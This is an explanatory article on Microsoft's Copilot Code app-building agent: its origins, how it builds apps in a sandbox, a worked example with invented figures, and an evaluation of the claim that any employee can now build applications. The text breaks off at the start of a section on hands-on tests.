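# Code, the app-building tool in Microsoft's Copilot app

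## What Code is and where it came from

Code, or Copilot Code in full, is the part of Microsoft's Copilot app that builds software from a plain-language description. A user describes what an app, dashboard, tracker or automation should do, and the tool produces a working version that the user can try, change with further requests and share with colleagues. Copilot is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, and the Copilot app is where people chat with the assistant, give it tasks and work on Office files. Microsoft announced Code on 25 September 2026 and aimed it at people who are not software engineers.

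In *Copilot Code*, the blog post that accompanied the tool's first release, Marc Wautier of Microsoft gives the example of a business leader who has to close a revenue gap across several national markets. The relevant figures are spread across tables in Power BI, Microsoft's data-analysis program, as well as documents, meetings and conversations. The leader describes the goal, answers some clarifying questions, and gets what Wautier calls "a live control center", an interactive application that draws on current data and recalculates the effect on the business whenever the leader changes an assumption about where to invest. If priorities shift a month later, the leader can ask for another chart or data source without starting over. Wautier names no customer and reports no results, so the example shows what Microsoft intends the tool to do but gives little evidence of how well it works. Some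 of the other uses in the post are much simpler, such as a calculator for the value of a deal or a widget with the numbers that someone checks every morning.

### Agents, harnesses and building by description

*Microsoft has begun rolling out Copilot Code for building apps* (Mangalam, 2026) describes Code as a coding agent. A coding agent is an AI model that writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps towards a goal. An ordinary chatbot can also write code, but the person then has to save it in the right files, install whatever it depends on, run it, and work out why it fails. An agent does most of this work for them.

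A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program by itself. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, provides those abilities. It passes the request and the relevant files to the model, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the output so that the model can correct mistakes. Suppose someone asks for a tracker of overdue invoices, and the model's first version fails when the harness runs it because the spreadsheet stores its dates as plain text. The harness returns the error message, and the model rewrites the line that reads the dates. The user may notice only a short wait. Quickenden (2026), in *Code in Microsoft 365 Copilot is here*, reports that Code has the same harness as GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for professional developers, and likens it to Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

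Many people call this way of making software "vibe coding", a phrase that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. He meant accepting the code that a model produces without reading it, and judging the program by what it does on the screen. People now use the phrase for almost any way of making software by describing it. Code allows vibe coding in both senses. According to Microsoft, users can work entirely from a live preview without seeing any code, or they can open the code, edit it directly and use a terminal, a text window for typing commands.

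AI models could turn descriptions into code well before September 2026, but according to Wautier, people still had to set up a place for the program to run, give colleagues access to it, and maintain it. Microsoft's claim to offer something new therefore depends heavily on the environment around the tool, Microsoft 365. This subscription bundles Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, online storage and, for organisations, the meeting and chat program Teams. Microsoft sells it to companies, schools and households.

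An organisation that subscribes receives a tenant, its own closed area of Microsoft's cloud. The tenant holds employees' accounts, mail and documents, and the administrators' rules about who may open what. Many organisations share the same Microsoft data centres, but an employee of one cannot access another's tenant without an invitation. This boundary matters for a tool like Code because a useful workplace app usually needs data that the company wants to keep inside its tenant.

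Code first reached users through the Frontier program, Microsoft's early-access program for Copilot features that are not yet generally available. MSDynamicsWorld, a trade publication on Microsoft's business software, describes the program as giving customers "access to the latest agents and features". Companies in the program accept that these tools are unfinished.

### Copilot before the rebuild

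Microsoft had made much the same promise to Frontier customers a year earlier. On 28 October 2025 it released two agents to them, App Builder and Workflows, which made small apps and automations from a conversation with Copilot (Microsoft, 2025). Charles Lamanna, who then ran Microsoft's business Copilots, wrote that employees could now create apps, workflows and agents "just as easily as having a conversation", as MSDynamicsWorld reported. In *Copilot as a platform*, Niiranen (2026), a consultant on Microsoft's app-building tools, dismisses these first experiments as demos made to show that Microsoft's AI could produce "vibe apps" too. He complains that the apps were "unmanaged", but credits Microsoft with building something more sensible behind the interface of Code.

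In the summer of 2025, customers complained about Copilot's bugs and said it did a poor job of handling Excel and PowerPoint tasks for them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who relays reporting by The Information. Lamanna proposed to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the company pay Anthropic for its models, although Microsoft had built Copilot on models from its partner OpenAI. Lamanna recalls that the idea was "heresy" at the time.

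Few companies were paying, either. Microsoft sells the full business version of Copilot by the seat, meaning a licence for one employee on top of the ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription. In the autumn of 2025 a leaked figure put adoption at 2 percent after two years on the market. Niiranen took it as a sign of commercial failure but does not say where the leak came from, so it deserves less weight than the numbers Microsoft has since given investors. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that the company gave the first of these on its earnings call of 28 January 2026, when it counted 15 million paid seats among 450 million commercial subscribers, or about 3.3 percent. The count excludes consumer subscriptions and business subscribers who use the basic Copilot Chat without a paid seat, so it measures how many seats companies have bought rather than how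 many people use some form of Copilot.

Six months later the number had doubled. On the July earnings call, Nadella put it at more than 30 million paid seats, a little under 7 percent of the same 450 million. *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026) and The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI ‘super app’* (2026) both report the figure. The Next Web concluded that not many people pay for Copilot yet, and also reported Microsoft's statement that weekly engagement with Copilot now rivals that of Outlook and Teams. Both claims can be true. Sales were growing quickly when Microsoft rebuilt the app, but more than nine in ten business subscribers still had no paid seat.

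Meanwhile, Microsoft's competitors were expanding into workplaces. Reuters reporters described Microsoft as racing to take Copilot beyond chat and to boost adoption against ChatGPT and Claude (*Microsoft revamps Copilot with code generation, agentic AI tools*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). In July, OpenAI unveiled its own "super app", a single program that combines a chatbot, a coding assistant and agents that act on the user's behalf. Anthropic had merged its task-running agent, also called Cowork, into the Claude chatbot. The commercial logic of a super app is that people will spend most of their day in the first app they open in the morning. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*, sees Microsoft's version as an attempt to keep customers in one environment for chat, delegated work and coding.

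Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, writes that Nadella wanted to win subscriptions and to keep new AI rivals from sidelining Microsoft's lucrative Office programs. Someone who can get a working budget model from Claude, for example, has less reason to open Excel. Microsoft had also released so many products under the Copilot name that, according to critics, customers could no longer tell them apart.

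### The merger and the launch

Fortune revealed Microsoft's plan for a single Copilot app, which had the internal slogan "Delivering one Copilot", in May 2026. In June, Nadella promised a Copilot super app at Build, Microsoft's yearly developer conference (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new OS for work’*, citing GeekWire). On the July earnings call, he confirmed that the app would serve both consumers and businesses and would arrive within the year. The Next Web doubted the design. Microsoft had spent months adding Copilot throughout Office, and users had objected so strongly to a floating button that the company had to let them hide it. Putting everything in one app might tire them further.

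Microsoft began by merging two existing apps with confusingly similar names, Microsoft Copilot for consumers and Microsoft 365 Copilot mainly for work. Herrera reported that in the week of 13 August the company started moving a small group of users to a common version, which used colour to show whether they had signed in with a business or personal account. From 18 August, consumers lost several features, including Group Chat, Podcasts and Deep Research, which wrote long reports from many sources. People with work accounts saw little more than a new icon and name.

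Microsoft says users can sign in to the merged app with a personal account, a work account or both, and that nothing they enter under one account passes to the other. An organisation's controls over its tenant have not changed.

Nadella, Lamanna and Jacob Andreou, the 33-year-old executive who led the project, presented the finished design to corporate customers on Wednesday 23 September at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. On the same day Jared Spataro, chief marketing officer for AI at Work, published a letter to customers, *Building the system for AI at work* (Spataro, 2026). The letter was modest in tone, although Microsoft was about to relaunch its main AI product. Niiranen picked out the line "we're not the flashiest AI company out there".

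The public announcement followed on Friday 25 September, in Spataro's post "Introducing the new Copilot with Home, Code and Autopilot" on Microsoft's official blog. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app*, reprinted much of the text. The app now has three sections. Home combines Chat, for quick questions, with Copilot Cowork, an agent that takes a whole task and returns a finished result, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint built in. Autopilot is an always-on agent with its own identity and memory that keeps working towards a goal while its user is away. Code is the third section, and Spataro made the largest claim for it. Spataro argued that office work had so far come in files (documents, spreadsheets and slide decks) and that Code would add a fourth kind of thing, the small, purpose-built solution that "anyone can create to get a job done". Spataro also wrote that learning to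 make these solutions was becoming "as basic a skill as writing a memo or modeling a budget".

Microsoft left GitHub Copilot to developers and offered everyone else Code, a separate tool based on the same technology. The press had expected a somewhat different product. In August, Herrera had still listed GitHub Copilot itself among the parts of the coming super app. Annie Pearl, the corporate vice president in charge of the Copilot product, told Herrera that Code was for people other than software engineers, though it would grow more powerful over time.

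Commentators disagreed about how much of the consumer market Microsoft was giving up. Niiranen read the new app's slogan, "the AI built for work", as close to a surrender of that market to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He also saw it as the end of the effort, begun in October 2024, to make Copilot a personal companion for everyone. Herrera described the change as a return to basics. "Surrender" seems too strong, because the app still accepts personal accounts and has a free version, and Microsoft also promised a preview of Code to Premium and Pro subscribers. But nearly all the examples in the announcement came from office work, such as budgets and customer briefings.

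*Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* (Quickenden, 2026) counted Code among the most significant additions, but called Autopilot perhaps the most significant. Investors seemed pleased with the additions as a whole, and Microsoft's shares rose about 3 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Microsoft planned to release Code to customers in the Frontier program at the end of September, but began the release on 21 October.

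## How Code turns a description into a working application

Someone with access to Code opens the Copilot app, selects the Code tab and types a description of the software they want. According to the launch text that Gibson reprinted, users will soon be able to state what they need without choosing a tab, and Copilot will send the work to Chat, Cowork or Code. Until then, users have to recognise when a small program would solve their problem better than a document or a chat answer.

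### From a goal to a list of requirements

In the Code tab, users can choose a suggested prompt or write their own description of what the program must do, and add documents that explain it further. They also pick a build mode, with Medium as the default. These details come from a walk-through by the blogger jcgonzalezmartin (2026), in *Microsoft 365*. Higher modes use more Copilot Credits, Microsoft's billing unit for the tool, but the blogger does not explain what else the modes change. In other coding agents, a similar setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts.

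The first request can be very short. Quickenden (2026), in *Code in M365 Copilot is here…*, suggests asking for an interactive project tracker with status filters and email alerts. A programmer given that request would need to ask which statuses a project can have, who should get the alerts, and whether they should go out when a deadline passes or a few days before. According to Microsoft, Code asks the user clarifying questions before it builds anything.

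Code also uses the user's own work to fill in requirements left out of the prompt. It draws on emails, meetings, chats, documents and data from connected sources through Work IQ, the service that supplies Copilot with context. For the project tracker, it might take the statuses from the notes of a meeting where the team agreed that every project goes through a draft, a legal review and a launch. But it could also find an old email about a procedure the team has since dropped, and build the tracker to follow that procedure. Users therefore need to see which rules Code has picked up and where it found them. Microsoft's post on the release does not mention whether Code shows this.

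The context that helps the agent write a program is different from the data the finished program displays. The agent needs the tracker's three statuses once, when it writes the code. The tracker needs the current list of projects every time someone opens it, so it must stay connected to the place where the team stores that list. Otherwise, it may show outdated projects even if its statuses are correct.

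### Building in a sandbox

Once Copilot has the requirements, it "chooses an approach and builds it", according to the launch text. On an ordinary software project, a developer chooses which programming language to use, where to keep the data, and whether the program runs on one computer or on a server. For example, a project tracker for one person can store its records in a file on that person's laptop, but a tracker that twelve people update needs shared storage and a way to sign in. Many non-programmers do not know that these choices exist, so it helps that Code makes them. One answer about who will use the app can change the whole design, because Copilot builds shared apps for Microsoft's own hosting service. Neither the launch text nor the October post lists the approaches open to Code or explains how it selects one.

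The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can run without free access to the rest of the computer or the network. Coding agents need this protection because they run code that nobody has checked yet. For example, if the agent writes a command to delete temporary files but names the wrong folder, the command can delete only files inside the sandbox, not someone's original documents elsewhere on the computer.

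Microsoft says that Code runs in a sandboxed environment, but has not said in its announcements whether Code uses the same sandboxes as GitHub Copilot. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs GitHub Copilot, introduced two kinds for that product in June (GitHub, 2026). A local sandbox isolates the agent's actions on the developer's machine, and a cloud sandbox runs on GitHub's servers. For both, the customer sets what the agent can do with files and the network.

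The version of Code for personal accounts on Windows, which Microsoft released to testers as a preview on 4 December, has a further safeguard. According to Estadão's Portuguese-language news story *Microsoft lança prévia do Copilot Code para testadores do Windows*, Code works in the project's folder and, by default, asks for permission before it opens other locations, connects to the web, runs commands or deletes files.

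A permission request protects people less reliably than a sandbox because it depends on the user's judgement, while a sandbox blocks an action whatever the user thinks of it. Most people can decide whether to delete a file whose name they recognise, but someone who has never programmed has little basis for approving a line of commands and may get into the habit of clicking "yes".

The user can watch the app take shape while the agent works. The blogger jcgonzalezmartin found that Code had written a web application, which runs in a browser, using quite a few TypeScript files. TypeScript is a stricter form of JavaScript, the standard language of interactive web pages. A programmer can declare that a deadline must be a date and an amount must be a number, and checking software then flags many mix-ups before the program runs. This suits an agent, which can read the warnings and correct its own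 code. The blogger does not report how long the build took or how many corrections the app needed.

### Trying the app and changing it

The user now has a live preview, a running copy of the app beside the conversation. In the project tracker, they can add a project, change its status and see whether the filter finds it. If finished projects clutter the list, the user can ask Code to hide them. The agent edits the program, and the user tests it again. According to Microsoft, people can add business logic (the rules the app uses for calculations and decisions) the same way.

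Quickenden lists validation as a separate step, after the user has reviewed and refined the first version. This makes sense because a preview shows some faults much more clearly than others. A missing button is easy to spot, but an alert scheduled for next Tuesday looks the same on the screen whether or not it will work. To find out, the user has to create a test project due today and wait for the email.

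People who know some programming can work on the code themselves, using files and tools on their own computer. Changing a warning period from seven days to ten, for example, may be quicker by editing one number in the code than by describing the change and waiting for the agent. Engineers can also improve an app that a colleague has made and published. *Microsoft overhauls Copilot with new coding, document editing features* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the example of a developer who connects the app to an outside service. Code does not require an account with GitHub, the website where developers store and share code.

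Finally, the user decides where to keep the project. A personal tool can stay on the user's device, where they refresh it as needed. To share a project with others, the user publishes it to a cloud environment that Microsoft manages.

### What Code can make

Microsoft lists apps, trackers, dashboards, automations, workflows and widgets among the things people can build. It does not define these terms strictly, and they overlap, since a tracker may contain a dashboard. Spataro's launch text contrasted all of them with files. That contrast fits documents and slide decks, which hold content for a person to read or edit, better than it fits spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet with formulas is, in effect, a small program.

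A desktop widget is a small panel that stays on the screen and uses code to fetch and show a few facts, such as the day's sales figures. The same figures may already be in a spreadsheet, but the user has to open the file and find the right cells, and might overwrite one by accident.

A tracker follows things that change over time. It needs somewhere to store its records, a form for adding and updating them, and filters for finding them. Estadão reports that one of Microsoft's examples for personal users is a reading log that lists books and the reader's progress through each. Offices often keep such lists in Excel. If one person types "finished" and another types "done", a filter for either word misses some entries. A form with a fixed menu of statuses prevents this. Excel can offer a menu too, but someone has to know about the feature and set it up.

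Deutscher gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a business analyst who wants to follow store sales. It would combine charts, a connection to the sales data, and controls for choosing a region or a period. A written report has figures only up to the day it was finished and covers only the questions its author thought of. With the dashboard, a manager who wonders whether a single store caused a bad month can select that store to check. A home version might show spending by week, month and year in categories such as food and rent.

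Automations may have hardly any screen. An automation is a series of steps and something that starts them, such as a date, a new email or a click. For example, Code can sort a crowded Downloads folder into folders by month, and Microsoft mentions an app that reduces a monthly office process to a few clicks. People usually call an automation a workflow when it passes a job through several stages, as when an expense claim goes to a manager for approval and then to the accounts department. A document can set out the same procedure, but a person has to carry it out. Someone may notice a wrong number on a dashboard in time, but a faulty automation may already have moved the files or sent the emails.

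A cloud-hosted internal app runs on Microsoft's servers, so colleagues can open it from their own computers. It has pages for people to use, code behind those pages, and usually some shared data. One example Microsoft suggests is a quote calculator made from a price list in Excel. If a sales team shares the workbook, people will make copies, and someone will eventually send a customer last year's prices. In a shared app, everyone enters a product and quantity on the same page and gets a quote from the same list, so the owner only has to change a price once. But a salesperson with an unusual order can add a line to a workbook in seconds, and can't enter it in an app that has no field for it.

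### The revenue gap, with numbers

In Microsoft's main example, a business leader has to close a revenue gap across several markets. The app is a dashboard with an underlying calculation. Microsoft gives no figures for it, so all the numbers below are invented, and small enough to check by hand.

A company sells in Germany, Brazil and Japan, and expects to miss its yearly sales target by $10 million. Its leader has $3 million for extra marketing and wants to know where to spend it.

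| Market (invented figures, in $ millions) | Target | Forecast | Gap | Extra sales per $1 million of marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 40 | 37 | 3 | 2 |
| Brazil | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Japan | 30 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 10 | |

The targets might come from a planning document, the forecasts from Power BI, and the last column from estimates that regional managers gave in a meeting. Code would gather these inputs and ask about anything missing, such as whether the leader wants to close the gap in every market or only in total. In this example, the leader wants to close the total gap. The app then multiplies the marketing money for each market by the extra sales each dollar should bring in, adds up the results and subtracts the sum from the total gap.

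If each market gets $1 million, the extra sales total $9 million (2 + 4 + 3), which is $1 million short of the company's target. Brazil looks like the best investment, so the leader drags a slider to move Germany's $1 million there. The $2 million in Brazil now brings in $8 million and the $1 million in Japan brings in $3 million, for a total of $11 million, which is $1 million above the target.

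Then the manager in Brazil reports that a large retailer has dropped the company's products, so the leader lowers Brazil's estimate from 4 to 1. The plan that favoured Brazil now yields 5 and leaves a gap of 5, while the even split yields 6 and leaves a gap of 4. The leader can see at once that the even split has become the better plan. Similarly, if Japan's forecast in Power BI falls from 27 to 25, the starting gap automatically grows from 10 to 12.

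Some changes require the agent to rewrite the formula, not just update the inputs. The first version of this app assumes that a second million spent in the same market works as well as the first, which is seldom true of advertising. The leader could put Brazil's estimate back to 4 and tell Code that a second million brings in only half as much. Brazil would then yield 4 + 2 = 6 from its two million, and Japan would still yield 3. The total of 9 would match the even split, so the apparent advantage of favouring Brazil would disappear. Code can make this change from one sentence, but the leader has to realise it is needed, and both versions look equally convincing in the preview.

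An experienced Excel user could do the same sums in a small workbook, which would also recalculate whenever an input changed. Microsoft contrasts the app with a static file that people have to rebuild each time, but that describes a slide deck much better than a spreadsheet. Code does the work of collecting the figures, writing the formulas and designing a page with sliders and charts, but it makes the formulas harder to inspect. A leader who doubts a figure in Excel can click on the cell and read its formula. In the app, the formula is a line of TypeScript, and a leader who cannot read it has to ask Code for an explanation or try some numbers with a known answer.

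### Platforms, data sources and limits

For organisations, Code runs in the Copilot app on Windows, Mac and the web, according to Quickenden, who mentions no phone version. Giret (2026), in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available in Preview*, describes the preview for personal accounts as part of the Windows app. It is open to testers in the United States and Canada who subscribe to Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro and have version 157.0.4341.60 or later of the app.

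Once personal users have granted Code access, they can give it documents, spreadsheets, PDFs, images and presentations from their computer. Microsoft suggests, for instance, that students turn their class notes into a quiz that records which questions they keep getting wrong. Business users can use the wider range of sources that Work IQ covers. According to the launch text, plugins, the add-ons that connect Copilot to other programs, will "sync automatically", which presumably means people do not have to set them up again for Code.

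Microsoft scheduled an extension of Work IQ for public preview on 30 September, according to *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026). The extension lets Copilot draw on company data in Dynamics 365, where companies keep customer records, and in Power Platform, Microsoft's family of tools for building business apps. A sales manager could then look up past deals or support tickets without opening another program.

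Fabric IQ, a related service, gives Copilot the context of a company's business data, including more than 20 million semantic models in Power BI. A semantic model describes what the tables in a database mean and how they relate to each other. It might specify that "revenue" excludes tax and refunds. Without one, an agent that finds three columns with "revenue" in their names has to guess which one the company uses for its targets. At the launch in September, Fabric IQ worked in Chat and Cowork, but Millward reports that Microsoft promised only that it would come to Code "soon".

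That matters for the revenue-gap example because some of the leader's figures are in Power BI tables. Code may be able to reach them another way, such as through a plugin or a file the leader exports. In its October post, Microsoft presents the example as something people can do with Code, but doesn't explain which connection brings in the tables or how often the app updates them.

The same post does not name the AI model that writes the code, although the quality of the program depends heavily on the model. Code shares a harness with GitHub Copilot, but this does not identify the model because engineers can run many different models in one harness. Microsoft also does not say whether Code can write in languages other than TypeScript, how much data an app can handle, how long a typical build takes or how often the agent fails to produce a working program. A company would have to try Code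 to find out whether it could handle, say, two million sales records.

Microsoft recommends moving a project to GitHub once it has spread from one user to a small team and needs links to other business systems, custom logic and regular maintenance. Professional engineers can then review the code there and take over its development.

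## The claim that any employee can now build applications

Code's agent writes, runs and corrects the program, so in principle a payroll clerk can get custom software without learning a programming language. Several news outlets have come close to concluding from this that anyone can build applications.

### What the press and Microsoft wrote

The closest published wording to "any employee can now build applications without writing code" comes from two stories, published more than a year apart and about different products. In *Copilot Code brings Satya Nadella's no-code AI development vision to Windows*, published by Windows Central on 7 December, Endicott (2026) reported that Microsoft wants "anyone with an idea" to be able to build an app, and that some people can now try this "without writing code". In October 2025, VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Copilot can now build apps and automate your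 job* described App Builder and Workflows, the forerunners of Code, as tools that "let employees build applications" with "no coding required".

Endicott's "anyone" describes Microsoft's goal, but only testers with personal subscriptions can try this version of Code. The broadest recent wording about Code therefore comes from a story about home users, and the word "employees" comes from a story about an older product.

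Other reports were more restrained. On 25 September, Reuters wrote that Code lets "users" build apps, and Constantin wrote "people" in The Next Web. Four days later, in *Microsoft Rebuilds Copilot Around Home, Code, Autopilot*, published in the trade publication CRN, Millward (2026) wrote only that the tool creates applications from natural-language prompts. In December, Estadão described Code as an AI that makes apps for people who cannot program, without saying that all of them will succeed.

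Microsoft's wording depended on the audience. In the title of its October post, Microsoft promised to make the power of coding "accessible to everyone", and Spataro had written in the launch text that "anyone" could create small solutions. Nicole Dezen, Microsoft's chief partner officer, was more careful in a message to partners, the companies that sell and install Microsoft's products. Quickenden reports that Dezen described Code as "extending solution-building to more knowledge workers". Knowledge workers are people who mainly handle information, so the phrase leaves out warehouse workers who have no company laptop. Dezen's claim also requires much less than "everyone" does, since it would be true if a few thousand accountants started making their own trackers.

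### The case for building by non-developers

Marc Wautier, who wrote the October post, begins by claiming that "people closest to the problem often know exactly what would fix it". On an ordinary software project, these people have to explain their work to a developer who has never done it, and they tend to leave out whatever they no longer notice. A payroll clerk may know that the night shift at one site always sends in its hours a day late, but not think to mention it. The developer might then build an app that closes the month too early. A clerk who builds the app would see the missing hours in the preview and ask for a later deadline.

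Wautier also writes that people can do this "without a development budget or engineering experts". The saving matters most for small jobs. Suppose the clerk spends two hours a month copying overtime from emails into a spreadsheet, and a developer would need 40 hours to understand the job, build an app and test it. The company would need 20 months to recover those hours, and a developer's hour usually costs more than a clerk's, so a sensible IT department would turn the request down. If the clerk can build the same app in four hours, the company recovers the time in two months. Most companies have plenty of chores like this that are too small for a software project, so on this argument Code would mainly produce software that nobody would otherwise have written.

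Microsoft executives have long believed that demand of this kind is enormous. Charles Lamanna called it "basically unquenchable" in Semafor's *AI is spurring the rise of the novice coder* in October 2023. The article was about Power Apps, Microsoft's older tool for making business apps with little or no code. Lamanna said that some of its biggest users worked in corporate finance and human resources, and that Toyota had told employees to use it for improvements in areas such as logistics. At the Australian telecoms company Telstra, one employee built an app that replaced more than 100 others. Lamanna ran the business that sold Power Apps, and these are the kind of successes a seller would choose, but they show that people outside the software industry were building useful business software before Code existed.

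Spataro argues more broadly that making small programs will become as ordinary a part of office work as writing a memo or modelling a budget. Lamanna had said much the same a year earlier, in an interview for The Letter Two's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Gets the Power to Build Apps and Automate Workflows* (2025): "everybody who uses Office should be able to do some lightweight development".

Spataro's two comparisons imply very different numbers of app builders. Nearly everyone in an office can write a memo, but far fewer can build a budget model that others would trust, even though Excel has been on their computers for decades. Building an app is more like building a budget model, because both require working out rules and checking the results. If the skill spreads the way budget modelling did, a typical department will have a few people who are good at it and many who ask them for help. That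 would still be a large change for companies where only the IT department makes software.

Supporters can also point out that beginners can now put their questions to an AI assistant. Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, told Semafor that as a young programmer he had to find a computer club to get his questions answered, and he welcomed an assistant "that doesn't judge us". In Microsoft's feature *Vibe coding and other ways AI is changing who can build apps*, an employee who works on cloud software says that "anyone can do it". The feature describes how a colleague of an employee named Fowler turned one of Fowler's apps into a website that the team uses every day, without writing any code. But the colleague started with a working app and had access to its maker, advantages that a payroll clerk will often lack.

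### The case for doubt

The sceptics mainly argue that writing the code was never the only obstacle, because an app also needs a server, a way to sign in, data protection, money to run it and someone to maintain it. Microsoft accepts much of this. Wautier wrote that "code alone is not a usable solution", and Microsoft offers its hosting service, Copilot Managed Runtime, as the remedy.

Niiranen, the consultant who dismissed App Builder as a demo, thinks this hosting service matters more than the tab where people type their requests. Niiranen believes Microsoft's "real agenda" is to make Copilot a platform for hosting apps, including apps that people build with other companies' AI tools. Niiranen says the service answers a real need, in terms that IT departments will like. This praise supports the sceptics' point about code. If a company can get its apps from any of several AI tools, generating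 the code is the easy part, and the company still has to find somewhere safe to run them.

The hosting service also limits who can build. Niiranen quotes David Blyth's announcement, which says the IT department keeps control over "who is able to build over which enterprise data sources". This is sensible, since few companies would want every employee to connect a home-made app to the salary database. But it means that an employee with the tool and the skill to build an app may still need permission before the app can use company data.

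Maintenance also weakens the economic argument. Suppose the clerk's overtime app needs an hour and a half of attention each month, because the overtime form changes, a colleague gets stuck or a total looks wrong. The net saving falls from two hours a month to half an hour, so the clerk needs eight months instead of two to recover the four hours spent building it. The clerk may still think the app worthwhile, but the case for it is much weaker, and the next person in the job may not want to take it on. The Telstra example, in which one app replaces 100, also shows how many apps a company can accumulate.

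Microsoft's advice to bring in professional engineers as a project grows also concedes that an app can outgrow the employee who made it.

Other sceptics worry about data. Reworked's *Microsoft 365 Copilot App Builder* quotes two critics of the earlier tool. Narasimhan recalls a breach at Disney in 2024, when attackers used an employee's compromised laptop to copy large amounts of data from the company's Slack channels. Andrew points to a critical flaw that had already affected Copilot that year and finds it "not comforting" that conversations with an assistant can now produce automated workflows. The Disney breach is weak evidence about the security of apps built by employees, because the attackers did not get in through one. It does show how much sensitive material workplace chats contain, and Code draws on chats, emails and meetings to work out what an app should do.

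Similar promises accompanied earlier Microsoft tools. When Microsoft added Copilot to Power Apps in 2023, the trade publication AI Business ran the headline *Microsoft's AI Tool Lets Anyone Build Business Apps*. Microsoft went further in its own announcement from that period, writing that its existing low-code tools, with which people assemble apps mainly from menus and ready-made parts, "already" gave this opportunity to "anyone, regardless of their technical ability". In October 2025, Microsoft said that App Builder would produce working apps "in minutes", with no need to set up a database. On 10 September 2026, two weeks before it announced Code, Microsoft promised full business apps through conversation in two other products (Cunningham, 2026, *Build business apps with Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio*).

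If anyone could already build apps in 2023, it is hard to see what was left for later tools to achieve. One possible answer is that the technology has changed a great deal since then, and an agent that runs a program and corrects its own mistakes can help people who gave up on menus and formulas. That is a fair answer about what the tools can do, but not about how many people will use them. Power Platform, the family that includes Power Apps, had more than 56 million monthly users by October 2025, according to The Letter Two, equal to about an eighth of Microsoft's 450 million commercial subscribers. That figure may include people who only fill in a holiday request on a colleague's app, so the number who build apps could be far smaller.

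The simplest objection is that most employees could not open Code. In September, the launch text that Gibson reprinted promised broad availability "in the coming weeks". *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) used the same phrase on 17 November, when the hosting service was generally available but Code still was not. Quickenden wrote in October that Code required no coding experience, but also that it was arriving through the Frontier program, which restricted access. According to jcgonzalezmartin, an organisation must also set a spending policy before its employees can use Code, and both making and using an app consume Copilot Credits.

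Foley thinks the new Copilot app is meant to keep customers from switching to other companies' tools. If so, Microsoft has a commercial reason to market it to everyone. That is a reason to want evidence from someone other than Microsoft, but it doesn't count against Code itself.

### What evidence would settle it

Niiranen complains that many of Microsoft's partners pretended Copilot was going well last year and treated customers who saw no benefit as if they were "holding it wrong". Supporters of the claim that any employee can build applications can defend it in the same way, by blaming each failure on the person who wrote the prompt. Deciding beforehand what would count as success or failure for each part of the claim helps to avoid this.

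"Without writing code" can mean just that the user types no code. One recorded session would show that this is possible, and Microsoft's live preview makes it very plausible. The phrase is more useful if it means that people who cannot read code can get a program they have good reason to trust. A trial could test this by asking 50 office workers who have never programmed to build an overtime calculator. The researchers would then test each app on 20 timesheets the workers had not seen, including some with night shifts and public holidays, and count how many apps calculate the correct pay for all 20.

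Asking the workers whether they trust their apps would be just as important, because someone who doesn't notice a wrong total won't ask Code to fix it and will pay people the wrong amount. The trial would confirm the claim if most of the apps were correct and the workers could usually spot the ones that weren't. It would refute the claim if many workers trusted wrong answers, or if many had to call a programmer. A second group should do the same task in Excel, since people make mistakes in spreadsheets too and a company needs to know which method produces fewer. An expert would also have to inspect the apps for security faults, because an app can calculate every payslip correctly and still show payslips to the wrong people. Demonstrations by Microsoft and reports from experienced developers can't answer these questions because neither shows how a beginner copes.

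It is fairer to read "any employee" as a typical office worker with no special training, because the literal claim would be false if a single person failed. That worker needs access to Code, permission to use the company's data, and a way to pay for the work. It is fairly easy to find out whether Code comes with the subscriptions that most employees already have, whether administrators must switch it on, and how much a typical app costs. If Code requires a licence that fewer than one in ten employees hold, the claim is false for now, however good the tool is.

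Access alone would not prove the claim, because people may have a tool and not use it. The most useful figure would be the share of people with access who have built something they still use a month later, broken down by job. If that group includes a reasonable number of clerks, nurses and shop managers, that would support the claim. If nearly all of them are analysts and people who already wrote complicated Excel formulas, then Code has mostly given a better tool to those who needed it least. The total number of apps would be weak evidence, because one enthusiast can make dozens.

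The meaning of "applications" matters because Microsoft uses the word for very different things. A widget that shows one person the morning's sales figures only has to satisfy that person, who will probably notice when it breaks, but a team's app has to work for colleagues who never saw the prompt. According to Microsoft, anyone in the organisation who has permission to see the underlying data can use a shared app. An independent tester could check this by signing in as employees with different permissions and comparing what they can see.

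Staying in use is a harder test for an app than working on the first day. A researcher could take 200 shared apps and check after six months how many still have users besides the maker, whether their data is current, and who repairs them. Some of the makers will have changed jobs by then. If their apps still run and a colleague can update them by asking Code, employees have built applications in the sense that a company needs, but if most of the apps are abandoned or show old figures, they have built prototypes. Some apps will probably have gone to professional engineers for rewriting. Those are the hardest to score because the employee did not deliver the finished application, although the engineers probably learned more about the job from a working model than they would have from a written request.

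## Whether people who cannot program get software they can rely on

Code reached its first customers on 21 October, and nobody has yet published a trial in which office workers who cannot program build apps with it. The evidence so far comes from specialists who have tried Microsoft's tools and from studies of similar tools made by other companies.

### Hands-on tests

The only detailed independent account of Code in use is a walk-through that jcgonzalezmartin published on 6 November. The post is mostly a tour of the screens. It mentions no failures or corrections, and it does not compare the app's output with answers known to be right.

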